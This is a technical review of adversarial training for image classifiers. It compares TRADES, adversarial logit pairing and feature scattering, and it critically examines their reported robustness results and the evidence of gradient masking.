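Other successors identify the same gap in the TRADES loss as MART but disagree with it about what to do, including whether difficult images need more emphasis or less. *A3T* (2022) attributes misclassification to nearby training images from other classes, which prevent the network from fitting the misclassified image. It perturbs those nearby images to lower their loss, which reduces their influence on the decision boundary. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (Dong, 2023) argues that aligning predictions on misclassified images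 is unnecessary or even harmful, since the network then copies a wrong answer. *Advancing Example Exploitation* (Ge, 2023) describes a variant of TRADES called SAT that gives the clean cross-entropy less weight on easily misclassified images, almost the opposite of MART's emphasis.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), published the year before TRADES, also penalised the difference between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of an image. Kannan and colleagues argued that plain adversarial training teaches a network to give both versions the same label, but not that they are more alike than two different images of the same class. Their method failed under later tests, and it is similar enough to TRADES to raise the question of whether TRADES fails too.

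The two methods differ in three parts of the training procedure:

| | Adversarial logit pairing | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Inner attack | Searches for a wrong label | Maximises the KL penalty |
| Cross-entropy with the true label | On clean and perturbed images | On clean images only |
| Penalty | Squared difference between logits | KL divergence between probabilities |

The logits 2, 1, 0 and 5, 4, 3 give the same probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but the squared difference between them is 27. Logit pairing penalises this squared difference, so it can penalise changes that don't affect the prediction. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the TRADES penalty, unlike the squared difference, uses a classification-calibrated loss.

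Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a budget of 16/255. They used targeted attacks of up to ten steps, which try to make the network choose a particular wrong class. Training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images gave 3.9% accuracy, and adding logit pairing raised it to 27.9%.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released logit-pairing model for up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom's team that the published figures came from unreleased models. In plots, the loss around test images was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps, but it still succeeded.

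Engstrom and colleagues criticised logit pairing for including the loss on clean images, because the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues involves only perturbed ones. TRADES departs further from that problem because it never applies the true label to a perturbed image, but later attacks lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than four points. The clean loss alone is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse of logit pairing, though the two tests used different images and budgets.

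Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that adversarial logit pairing may provide some robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. Two variants that need less compute, one pairing randomly chosen clean images and the other penalising large logits, only made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find.

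### Training on images without labels

The KL penalty doesn't use labels, but it can't train a classifier on its own, because a network that gives every image the same class probabilities has a penalty of zero. The cross-entropy term is needed to train the network to tell the classes apart.

Robust self-training, described in the previous section, therefore uses an ordinary network's predictions as labels in the cross-entropy term. In Raghunathan and colleagues' version, the penalty on an unlabelled image compares the trained network's prediction on the perturbed image with the ordinary network's prediction. The ordinary network stays fixed, so the network being trained can't reduce the penalty by becoming less confident about the clean image.

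Wang and colleagues compared robust self-training with UAT++, which has the same KL penalty but applies the cross-entropy to perturbed images. With 500,000 unlabelled images, UAT++ came close to the 63.1% robust accuracy of robust self-training, but its clean accuracy was 86.2% instead of 89.7%. This fits the purpose of the clean cross-entropy in TRADES, but the two training procedures may have differed in other ways. A version of MART reached 65.0% robust accuracy and 86.3% clean accuracy.

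### What happens as β increases

Zhang and colleagues trained the same network, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer relative of the wide residual networks), with ten values of β. They tested each version on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20 and a budget of 0.031. Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy gives the boundary error that the attack found:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured boundary error |
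|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

Between β = 1 and β = 5, the boundary error falls by 11.3 points and the natural error rises by 5.3, so robust accuracy improves by the difference of 6.0 points. The trade-off gets steadily worse as β increases. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.5, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. A slightly higher robust accuracy may not justify the loss of clean accuracy for a classifier that mostly receives unmodified images.

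Clean accuracy fell much less on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced it only from 99.4% to 99.2%, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST is an easier task. They recommend a β between 1 and 10, and used 1 and 6 for their main experiments.

### The original white-box results

For those experiments they trained the larger WRN-34-10 and attacked it with PGD-20, using steps of 0.003. The table includes three other methods that they tested in the same way:

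| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Penalty on changes under random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 1, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training. With β = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of plain adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher.

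The second row is a useful comparison because Zhang and colleagues trained that network with the same architecture, batch size, learning rate and number of inner steps. Its clean accuracy was about the same as the β = 6 model's, but its robust accuracy was almost 11 points lower. The third row shows why the inner attack matters. Like TRADES, that method penalises changes in the prediction, but it perturbs the images with random noise instead of searching for the worst perturbation. It gave almost no protection.

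Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of the β = 6 model only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Other kinds of attack lowered it further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues invited others to attack the published model and listed the results on the project's code page. The lowest accuracy listed there is 52.92%, from December 2020.

Some of the attacks in the original paper were too weak to be informative. Under the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, the β = 6 model had an accuracy of 81.24% and the β = 1 model 84.03%, close to their clean accuracies, so the less robust model appeared better. When Wang and colleagues attacked their own TRADES model with a version of C&W optimised by PGD, its accuracy fell to about 52%.

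### Black-box tests and the NeurIPS challenge

Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another. The TRADES model in this test was the one with β = 1, which had the higher clean accuracy. They compared it with a network that they had trained by plain adversarial training, with a clean accuracy of 85.49%:

| Source of the perturbations | Plain adversarial training | TRADES, β = 1 |
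|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | 84.39% | 87.60% |
| The other network in this table | 66.00% | 70.14% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that TRADES is more robust to black-box attacks. But perturbations from the ordinary network lowered each model's accuracy by only about one point, so TRADES leads in the first row almost entirely because it is more accurate on clean images. In the second row, TRADES lost 18.5 points and the other network lost 19.5. This slightly favours TRADES, although the two models faced perturbations from different sources. Both did much worse under white-box PGD, as expected if their gradients are useful for the attack.

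The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge provided an outside test of TRADES. Entrants defended classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The five best entries from the untargeted attack track were run against these classifiers, with access only to their predicted labels. The score was the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, measured by ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values).

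An entry based on TRADES finished first out of 1,995 submissions, with an average distance 11.41% greater than the runner-up's. Perturbations computed on a TRADES model also won the targeted attack track. Zhang and colleagues didn't choose the attacks, so the win is stronger evidence than their own black-box tests. But teams chose their own networks and training data as well as their training loss, so the margin can't be credited to the loss alone.

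## How does feature scattering generate its training examples?

Feature scattering perturbs a whole batch of images together, whereas the inner attack in TRADES perturbs each image separately to change that image's prediction as much as possible. Zhang and Wang argued that the attack in plain adversarial training can give away the correct class because it uses the true labels, and that it ignores how the images in a batch relate to one another.

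### Label leaking

A network trained on attacked images sometimes classifies them more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, observed this on ImageNet after training with the FGSM attack, and named it label leaking. FGSM calculates its perturbation from the true label in one simple step, so a network can learn to identify the class from the perturbation. If FGSM always brightened one corner of a cat photograph and darkened the same corner of a dog photograph, a network could answer correctly by looking only at that corner, and would appear robust to FGSM without being any better at recognising cats.

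To count leaked labels, Kurakin and colleagues attack each image twice, once using its true label and once without it. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the image perturbed using the label but misclassifies the one perturbed without it. In an older MNIST network, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or when it took several steps, presumably because the results were then less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues suggested using the network's own most likely label, or maximising the cross-entropy between its full predictions on the clean and perturbed images. TRADES's inner attack already compares these two predictions, and it takes ten steps. Label leaking is therefore a reason to avoid single-step attacks with true labels, but not a reason to prefer feature scattering to TRADES.

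Zhang and Wang accept that extra steps help, but object that training time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their attack takes a single step and uses no labels. In a published NeurIPS 2019 review of the paper, one reviewer noted that an attack could also avoid leaking label information by guessing the labels, and asked how feature scattering would compare with PGD training that did so.

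Training on an attack that doesn't use the true labels may still cause label leaking if the attack takes only one step. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking in networks trained with an attack that targeted the class the network considered least likely, regardless of the true label. The paper attributes this to a bend in the loss near each image. For small perturbations, the gradient at the attacked image pointed slightly against the gradient at the clean one, so a longer step in the original direction lowered the loss. It concludes that leaking can happen in any network trained on single-step examples.

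Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) describe a related failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Single-step training can produce a network whose loss curves so sharply near the training images that a single step finds only weak perturbations. The training loss is then low, although stronger attacks still succeed. Their analysis concerns attacks on the classification loss, but feature scattering also relies on the slope at one point, so generating perturbations without labels doesn't rule out this failure.

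### Images in isolation

The other complaint is about the direction in which label-guided attacks move images. Natural photographs occupy only a thin, curved region, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A label-guided attack pushes each image towards the current decision boundary, regardless of where the other images in the batch lie. According to Zhang and Wang, this tilts or shrinks the region from which the network learns, and concentrates the perturbations in the same few directions.

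Zhang and Wang illustrate the idea with points in two dimensions. The label-guided attack pushes the points towards the decision boundary, while feature scattering spreads them out with less distortion of their overall shape. They argue that this gives the network more varied training images, which should help because robust training needs more data than ordinary training. The drawing explains their motivation but can't show whether photographs behave the same way.

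### Distances between features, changes to pixels

Feature scattering generates its training examples by perturbing an image's pixels, with every change limited to the usual budget of 8/255. It uses the network's internal features only to choose among the allowed changes. Zhang and Wang write that the method generates images "through feature scattering in the latent space", which could be misread to mean that it perturbs the features themselves.

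A feature vector is a list of numbers that the network calculates from an image. Zhang and Wang use the logits, which are the network's outputs just before the softmax, so each CIFAR-10 image has ten features, one for each class. The attack measures how far the feature vectors have moved, then uses the gradient to change the pixels so that the vectors move further.

To compare the features f_i of clean image i with the features f′_j of perturbed image j, Zhang and Wang use the cosine distance:

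$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{f_i \cdot f'_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f'_j\|}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their Euclidean lengths. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction, so the distance between the logits 2, 1 and 0 and their doubled values 4, 2 and 0 is 0, although doubling raises the probability of the first class from 0.665 to 0.867.

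### Matching two sets of features

For a batch of n images, these distances form an n-by-n table called the cost matrix. With 60 images, it has 3,600 entries. To combine these entries into a single distance between the two sets, the method has to match clean features with perturbed ones.

A transport plan T makes this decision. Each clean image starts with a weight of 1/n, and T_ij is the part of image i's weight that the plan assigns to perturbed image j. A plan may divide an image's weight among several perturbed images, but it must use all of it, and every perturbed image must receive a total of 1/n. The optimal transport distance is the lowest total cost that any such plan can achieve:

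$$D = \min_{T}\; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad T_{ij} \ge 0,\quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{n},\quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{n}$$

Zhang and Wang chose the optimal transport distance over the KL divergence between the two sets because the divergence gives no useful gradient when the sets have no points in common. The optimal transport distance still changes in that case as the points move. TRADES also uses a KL divergence, but it compares two lists of class probabilities rather than two sets of points.

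An invented batch of two images shows the calculation. The clean images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack moves these to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All four lists have length 1, so each cost is 1 minus the dot product:

| | Perturbed image 1 | Perturbed image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each image has a weight of 1/2. Matching every image with its own perturbed copy gives a total of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. Uniform matching, which divides each image's weight equally between both copies, gives the average of all four entries, 0.3. No plan gives a total below 0.2, so 0.2 is the optimal transport distance.

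### The Sinkhorn solver

Finding the exact plan for a finite batch is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve, but training would have to solve it again for every batch. Zhang and Wang use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate plan by repeated multiplication. It adds a small reward for spreading the weight across many matches, and a regularisation setting r controls the size of this reward. The algorithm works as follows:

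1. Replace every cost C_ij with the number exp(−C_ij/r), so that cheap matches get large entries and expensive ones get tiny entries.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to 1/n.
3. Do the same for each column. This usually disturbs the row totals slightly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the totals are close to 1/n. The table is now the transport plan.
5. Multiply each entry of the plan by its cost and add up the results.

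With r = 0.1, the first step turns the costs 0.2 and 0.4 into 0.135 and 0.018. After scaling, the plan assigns 0.44 of each image's weight of 0.5 to its own copy and 0.06 to the other copy, for a total cost of 0.224. Zhang and Wang use r = 0.01, which makes the entries for cost 0.2 almost 500 million times larger than those for cost 0.4, and the total cost is then 0.2 to many decimal places. A very large r would split each image's weight evenly between the two copies, for a total cost of 0.3.

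### When two images trade places

Now suppose the attack moves the features much further, so that the two images swap features and the perturbed features are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Matching each image with its own copy would give a distance of 1, but optimal transport matches each clean image with the other image's copy. This gives a distance of 0 because the set of features hasn't changed.

Since these features are logits, the network's predictions for the two images have also swapped. If the images belong to different classes and the network originally classified both correctly, it now misclassifies both. Yet the objective has the same value as if the images had been left unchanged.

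The optimal transport distance can also rise without changing the predictions. Subtracting 1 from both logits of each image gives the features (0, −1) and (−1, 0). This raises the distance to 1 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The next table compares the three perturbations and adds the cross-entropy with the true labels, which is the same for both images and was 0.31 before the attack.

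| Perturbed features | Cost of matching each image with its own copy | Cost of uniform matching | Optimal transport distance | Cross-entropy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 of 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.31 | 2 of 2 |
| (0, −1) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 of 2 |

The optimal transport distance ranks these perturbations in the reverse order of the cross-entropy. The example is extreme, and a change of 8/255 may not produce such perturbations in a real network. But a milder version could easily occur in a large batch. If an attack gave several cat images dog-like features and as many dog images cat-like features, the batch's set of features would change relatively little, so the distance would understate the harm.

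*Machine learning adversarial attacks using partial sinkhorn optimization*, a later paper on attacks against whole datasets, limits the attacker with a transport distance and requires the transport to preserve labels. A similar rule in feature scattering would forbid matches between images of different classes, and the exchange would then have a distance of 1. But the attack would need labels, which Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid using.

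### Algorithm 1, step by step

Zhang and Wang's training procedure, also called Algorithm 1, combines the pieces in this way:

1. Read a batch of images and copy each one.
2. Change every pixel value of the copies by a random amount within the budget, from −8 to +8 on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Run the clean images and the copies through the network, and use their logits to calculate the cost matrix and the transport plan.
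4. Calculate how the distance D changes with each pixel value of the copies, keeping the plan fixed. Move every value by 8 in the direction that raises D, then return any value outside the permitted range to its nearest edge.
5. Calculate the cross-entropy on the copies with smoothed labels, and take one step on the weights to lower it.
6. Repeat with the next batch. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 runs make 200 passes through the training set.

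Feature scattering uses the clean images to compute the distance in steps 3 and 4, but not the loss in step 5. TRADES, by contrast, applies the true labels only to clean images.

The random start is necessary for the same reason as the noise in TRADES. Without it, each image would be matched with itself at zero distance, so D would start at its minimum and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

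Keeping the plan fixed in step 4 makes the gradient easier to calculate. This causes little error, because the plan already nearly minimises the total cost and a slight adjustment would barely change D.

The attack takes a single step as large as the whole budget. Suppose the budget is 8, a pixel's original value is 100, and the gradient points towards higher values. If the random start is 103, the step takes the pixel to 111 and the projection returns it to 108. If the start is 97, the pixel ends at 105. When the start is equally likely to fall on either side of the original, about half of these pixels end at the edge of the allowed range and the rest end between the original and that edge. The attack does not recompute the gradient after the step to check whether it has changed.

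Step 5 uses label smoothing of 0.5. In the convention described earlier, the target gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and each of the nine other classes 0.056. The loss is lowest, at 1.79, when the true class's logit is 2.2 above each of the others. A larger gap increases the loss. For example, the loss is 2.30 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other classes.

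One NeurIPS reviewer had never seen such strong smoothing in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and asked for a separate study of its effect.

### Why this is not a min-max problem

In plain adversarial training, the inner attack raises the same loss that the network then learns to lower. Feature scattering uses two different quantities, so Zhang and Wang describe it as a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimisation problem becomes part of another:

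$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x'_i, y_i; \theta) \quad \text{with} \quad (x'_1, \ldots, x'_n) = \arg\max D_\theta$$

The inner problem is to find perturbed images that maximise the distance D, and the outer problem is to find weights θ that minimise the cross-entropy L on those images. If D were the sum of the images' cross-entropies, both problems would use the same quantity and the method would become plain adversarial training, as Zhang and Wang point out.

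Separating the two quantities removes a guarantee of plain adversarial training, which would rule out every successful attack on the training images if the inner maximum were exact and the loss small enough. TRADES keeps a version of this guarantee because its inner attack maximises the same KL divergence that the loss penalises. With feature scattering, even a perfect search for the largest D could miss the most harmful perturbation. If the three perturbations in the table were the only ones possible, the attack would choose the last, and the network would never train on the exchange that makes both answers wrong.

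An experiment in speaker recognition suggests that this matters in practice. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained networks to identify 251 speakers from recordings, then attacked them with either feature scattering or PGD. Both attacks took ten steps and had the same budget:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under feature scattering | Accuracy under PGD |
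|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 97.64% | 81.19% | 14.86% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 97.30% | 96.57% | 78.22% |

Feature scattering was as effective as PGD against the ordinary network, so raising D can produce wrong answers. But feature scattering lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network by less than one point, while PGD lowered it by 19. Pal and colleagues suggest that feature scattering pushes features towards an unspecified class and cannot directly act on the margin between classes. If the same is true for images, its perturbations may become less useful for training as the network becomes more robust. Zhang and Wang's attack takes only one step, so it may be even weaker.

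Bilevel problems are also harder to optimise, because the perturbed images that maximise D change when the weights change. Plain adversarial training can ignore this effect if it has found the exact maximum, because small shifts in images that already maximise the loss barely change it. This doesn't hold when the images maximise something other than the training loss. Many methods with a Sinkhorn step inside a larger training problem therefore calculate how the step's solution responds to other changes, as *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* (2022) describes. Algorithm 1 treats the perturbed images as fixed when it updates the weights, so its steps may not follow the true gradient of the bilevel problem.

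### Does it regularise the batch as a whole?

Zhang and Wang claim a further benefit from perturbing images together. Their Theorem 1 states that feature scattering is equivalent to minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \lambda\, R_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. R is a regulariser, a term that favours some solutions over others, and λ is its weight. Zhang and Wang call R coupled because it depends on all the images jointly and isn't a sum of separate terms for each image. They conclude that the network learns from the relationships between images.

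The reviewers agreed that this theorem was "meaningless and should be removed", according to the meta-review published by NeurIPS (2019). Any training loss equals the clean loss plus the difference between the two, so one can always call that difference a regulariser. For any method with a loss of 1.5 on perturbed images and 0.6 on clean ones, setting λ to 1 and R to 0.9 satisfies the equation.

Calling the regulariser "coupled" doesn't fix the problem with the result, because Zhang and Wang don't formally define the term. The reviewers pointed out that adding an arbitrarily small joint term would make any regulariser coupled without changing the method's behaviour. They accepted the paper but encouraged Zhang and Wang to explain how the coupling happens instead. The final version still contains the theorem.

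When the transport plan matches a clean image partly with another image's copy, the features of each image affect the other's perturbation. This connection is stronger when their features are more similar. In the first two-image example, with r = 0.01, the plan assigns only about two billionths of each image's weight to the other image's copy, so the images are almost independent. If the transport cost of that match were only 0.01 higher than that of the match with its own copy, the share would be 27%. Images of the same class are the most likely to have such similar logits, so much of the connection may be between images that the network already classifies the same way.

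## What did feature scattering report, and which of its parts produced the result?

The theory does not show that feature scattering should be more robust than plain adversarial training. One NeurIPS reviewer was unsure whether to expect an improvement and therefore considered the experimental results particularly important.

### The setup and the baselines

Zhang and Wang trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, with 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images.

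They compared these networks with three baselines. They trained two of the baselines themselves, one on clean images and one by plain adversarial training with seven attack steps. They stopped training these two after 100 passes through the training data, half as many as the feature-scattering networks made, because accuracy had stabilised by then.

The third baseline comes from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), an earlier paper by the same two researchers. This method perturbs the labels as well as the images. Its inner attack takes one step towards the most likely wrong class. It then moves some of the target probability from the true class to the other classes, giving more to those to which the network assigns lower probability. Label smoothing is the special case in which every wrong class gets the same share.

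Zhang and Wang tested the networks with PGD and with a variant that replaces cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss. This loss is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class, so it is positive when the network misclassifies the input. CW-100 takes 100 steps to increase this loss.

### Results on three datasets

The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
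|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 91.2% | 70.7% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 62.4% | 60.6% |

Feature scattering was more accurate than plain adversarial training on clean images and under every attack. Its lead was 25.6 points under PGD-20 but only 15.2 under CW-100.

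The main tables in the feature scattering paper don't include TRADES. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that feature scattering beat TRADES by four points under a similar evaluation. The reviewer was probably comparing results from two different attacks, since four points is the difference between feature scattering's 60.6% under CW-100 and TRADES's 56.6% under PGD-20.

Feature scattering also led on the other two datasets:

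| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain adversarial training | 93.9% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| SVHN | Bilateral adversarial training | 94.1% | 53.9% | 50.3% | 48.9% |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.2% | 62.9% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain adversarial training | 59.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Bilateral adversarial training | 68.2% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
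| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 73.9% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 30.6% |

Zhang and Wang took the large lead on CIFAR-100 as further evidence that the relationships between images matter. But the size of that lead over plain adversarial training depends on the attack, with 23.9 points under PGD-100 and 7.6 under CW-100.

The bilateral rows for CIFAR-10 and SVHN also understate what that method had already achieved. They show networks trained with a budget of 8, but Wang and Zhang had obtained better results by training with a budget of 4 and still testing with 8:

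| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bilateral, training budget 4 | 92.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| SVHN | Bilateral, training budget 4 | 95.5% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 58.5% |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.2% | 62.9% | 52.0% | 50.8% |

Feature scattering had no advantage over this version on CIFAR-10 under CW-100, and on SVHN it scored more than seven points lower under both 100-step attacks.

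### Changing one part at a time

To find out what produced the improvement, Zhang and Wang trained further CIFAR-10 networks and changed only how they perturbed the images:

| Perturbation during training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Guided by the true label | 86.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

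The feature scattering paper concluded that feature scattering was the main contributor to the robustness. Under PGD-100, the label-guided network did 9.7 points better than the paper's plain adversarial training baseline, and feature scattering added a further 14.1 points. Since the label-guided network and the baseline both use the true labels, the 9.7 points must come from other differences in training, such as the label smoothing or the longer schedule.

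A separate experiment kept feature scattering but changed how it matched clean images with perturbed ones:

| Matching scheme | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, each image with the whole batch | 90.0% | 57.1% | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| Identity, each image with its own copy | 87.4% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Optimal transport | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

Identity matching, which uses no labels but treats each image separately, did only slightly better than the label-guided attack under PGD-100 (56.0% versus 54.5%). Avoiding labels by itself therefore explains little of the gain, most of which appeared only with optimal transport.

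This is hard to explain, because the Sinkhorn plan is almost the same as identity matching unless some matches have nearly equal costs. Zhang and Wang don't show how often costs are that close in real batches. They found that accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 58.7% with 40 images per batch to 68.4% with 60, then stayed about the same up to 80. They attributed the rise to better matching in larger batches.

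The choice of solver mattered less. Replacing Sinkhorn with another approximate method, IPOT, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.6% to 67.3% under PGD-100 and from 60.6% to 56.9% under CW-100.

### How much depends on label smoothing?

All the networks in both experiments used label smoothing of 0.5, so neither experiment could measure its effect. Wang and Zhang's earlier work suggests the effect is considerable. In a network trained on one-step perturbations towards the most likely wrong class, adding the same amount of smoothing raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.4% to 53.3%.

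When a reviewer asked for a similar test of feature scattering, Zhang and Wang varied the smoothing for both methods. The attack appears to have been PGD-100:

| Label smoothing | Plain adversarial training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| 0.1 | 46.4% | 56.2% |
| 0.3 | 46.1% | 61.8% |
| 0.4 | 46.2% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 46.1% | 68.4% |
| 0.7 | 46.8% | 71.2% |

Without label smoothing, feature scattering was 9.5 points worse than plain adversarial training. With smoothing of 0.5, it was 22.3 points better. The same smoothing barely changed plain adversarial training, so the reported result needs both feature scattering and strong smoothing. Zhang and Wang called smoothing necessary for their method, and argued that because scattering spreads out the features, the labels should be spread out too.

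Accuracy dips at 0.4, then jumps by 9.5 points at 0.5. Training runs may vary by several points, in which case the smaller differences in the other experiments mean little.

A more serious limitation is that all these experiments measure robust accuracy with attacks that follow the network's gradients. If optimal transport or smoothing masks those gradients, measured accuracy could rise without the network becoming more robust. The experiments can therefore show which parts raise accuracy under PGD and CW, but not which parts remove adversarial examples.

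### The evidence against gradient masking

On the method's project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) attribute the robustness to a real improvement in the model rather than to gradient masking. They base this on the results of white-box attacks and transfer attacks, which use perturbations generated on another network.

In the submitted paper, CW-100 perturbations transferred from an ordinary network lowered accuracy to 59.7%, slightly below the 60.6% under the same attack with full access to the model. All three NeurIPS reviewers found this suspicious. Zhang and Wang replied that they had entered white-box results in the table by mistake. In their corrected results, accuracy was 88.8% on perturbations from an ordinary network and 79.8% on those from a second feature-scattering network.

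The corrected figures pass the usual check for gradient masking, since the white-box attacks are stronger than the transferred ones. But perturbations computed on an ordinary network rarely fool any adversarially trained model, even one vulnerable to white-box attacks, like the network of Mądry and colleagues. The second feature-scattering network is a better source of perturbations only if its own gradients are useful. If feature-scattering training causes gradient masking, both networks probably have it, and perturbations computed on either would be weak.

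Zhang and Wang also plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one adversarial and one random, but two directions are very few for an image with 3,072 values. They then plotted the loss during PGD from 20 random starts, and it levelled off at similar values. This shows that the attack behaves consistently, but it could consistently miss the same adversarial examples.

Zhang and Wang then tried a greedy local search, an attack that uses no gradients, and accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.9%. This small drop is better evidence that the attack is weak than that the model is robust. CW-100 had already lowered accuracy by 29.4 points, so the local search missed almost all the adversarial examples that CW-100 had found. One reviewer considered the local search weak and asked for other attacks.

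*RayS* (2020) describes a much stronger attack that needs only the predicted label. The attack first moves every pixel value in the same direction and measures how far the image must move before the label changes. It then reverses the direction for large blocks of values, and later for smaller ones, keeping each reversal that shortens the distance. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 0.031, the feature-scattering model was 70.4% accurate under PGD-100 and 54.8% under CW-100, but only 44.5% under RayS. RayS was more successful even though it uses much less information about the model, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

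Not every gradient-free attack exposes the problem. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a feature-scattering model had 67.0% accuracy under SPSA, almost the same as its 67.5% under PGD. The NeurIPS reviewer had suggested SPSA, so running it might have reassured people that the model was robust.

### Warning signs in the original tables

The original tables already gave reasons for doubt. The next table shows how many points accuracy changed when Zhang and Wang increased the number of PGD steps, and when they kept 100 steps but switched to the CW loss:

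| Dataset | Training method | From PGD-20 to PGD-100 | From PGD-100 to CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial training | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | −1.9 | −8.0 |
| SVHN | Plain adversarial training | −1.9 | +1.3 |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | −10.9 | −1.2 |
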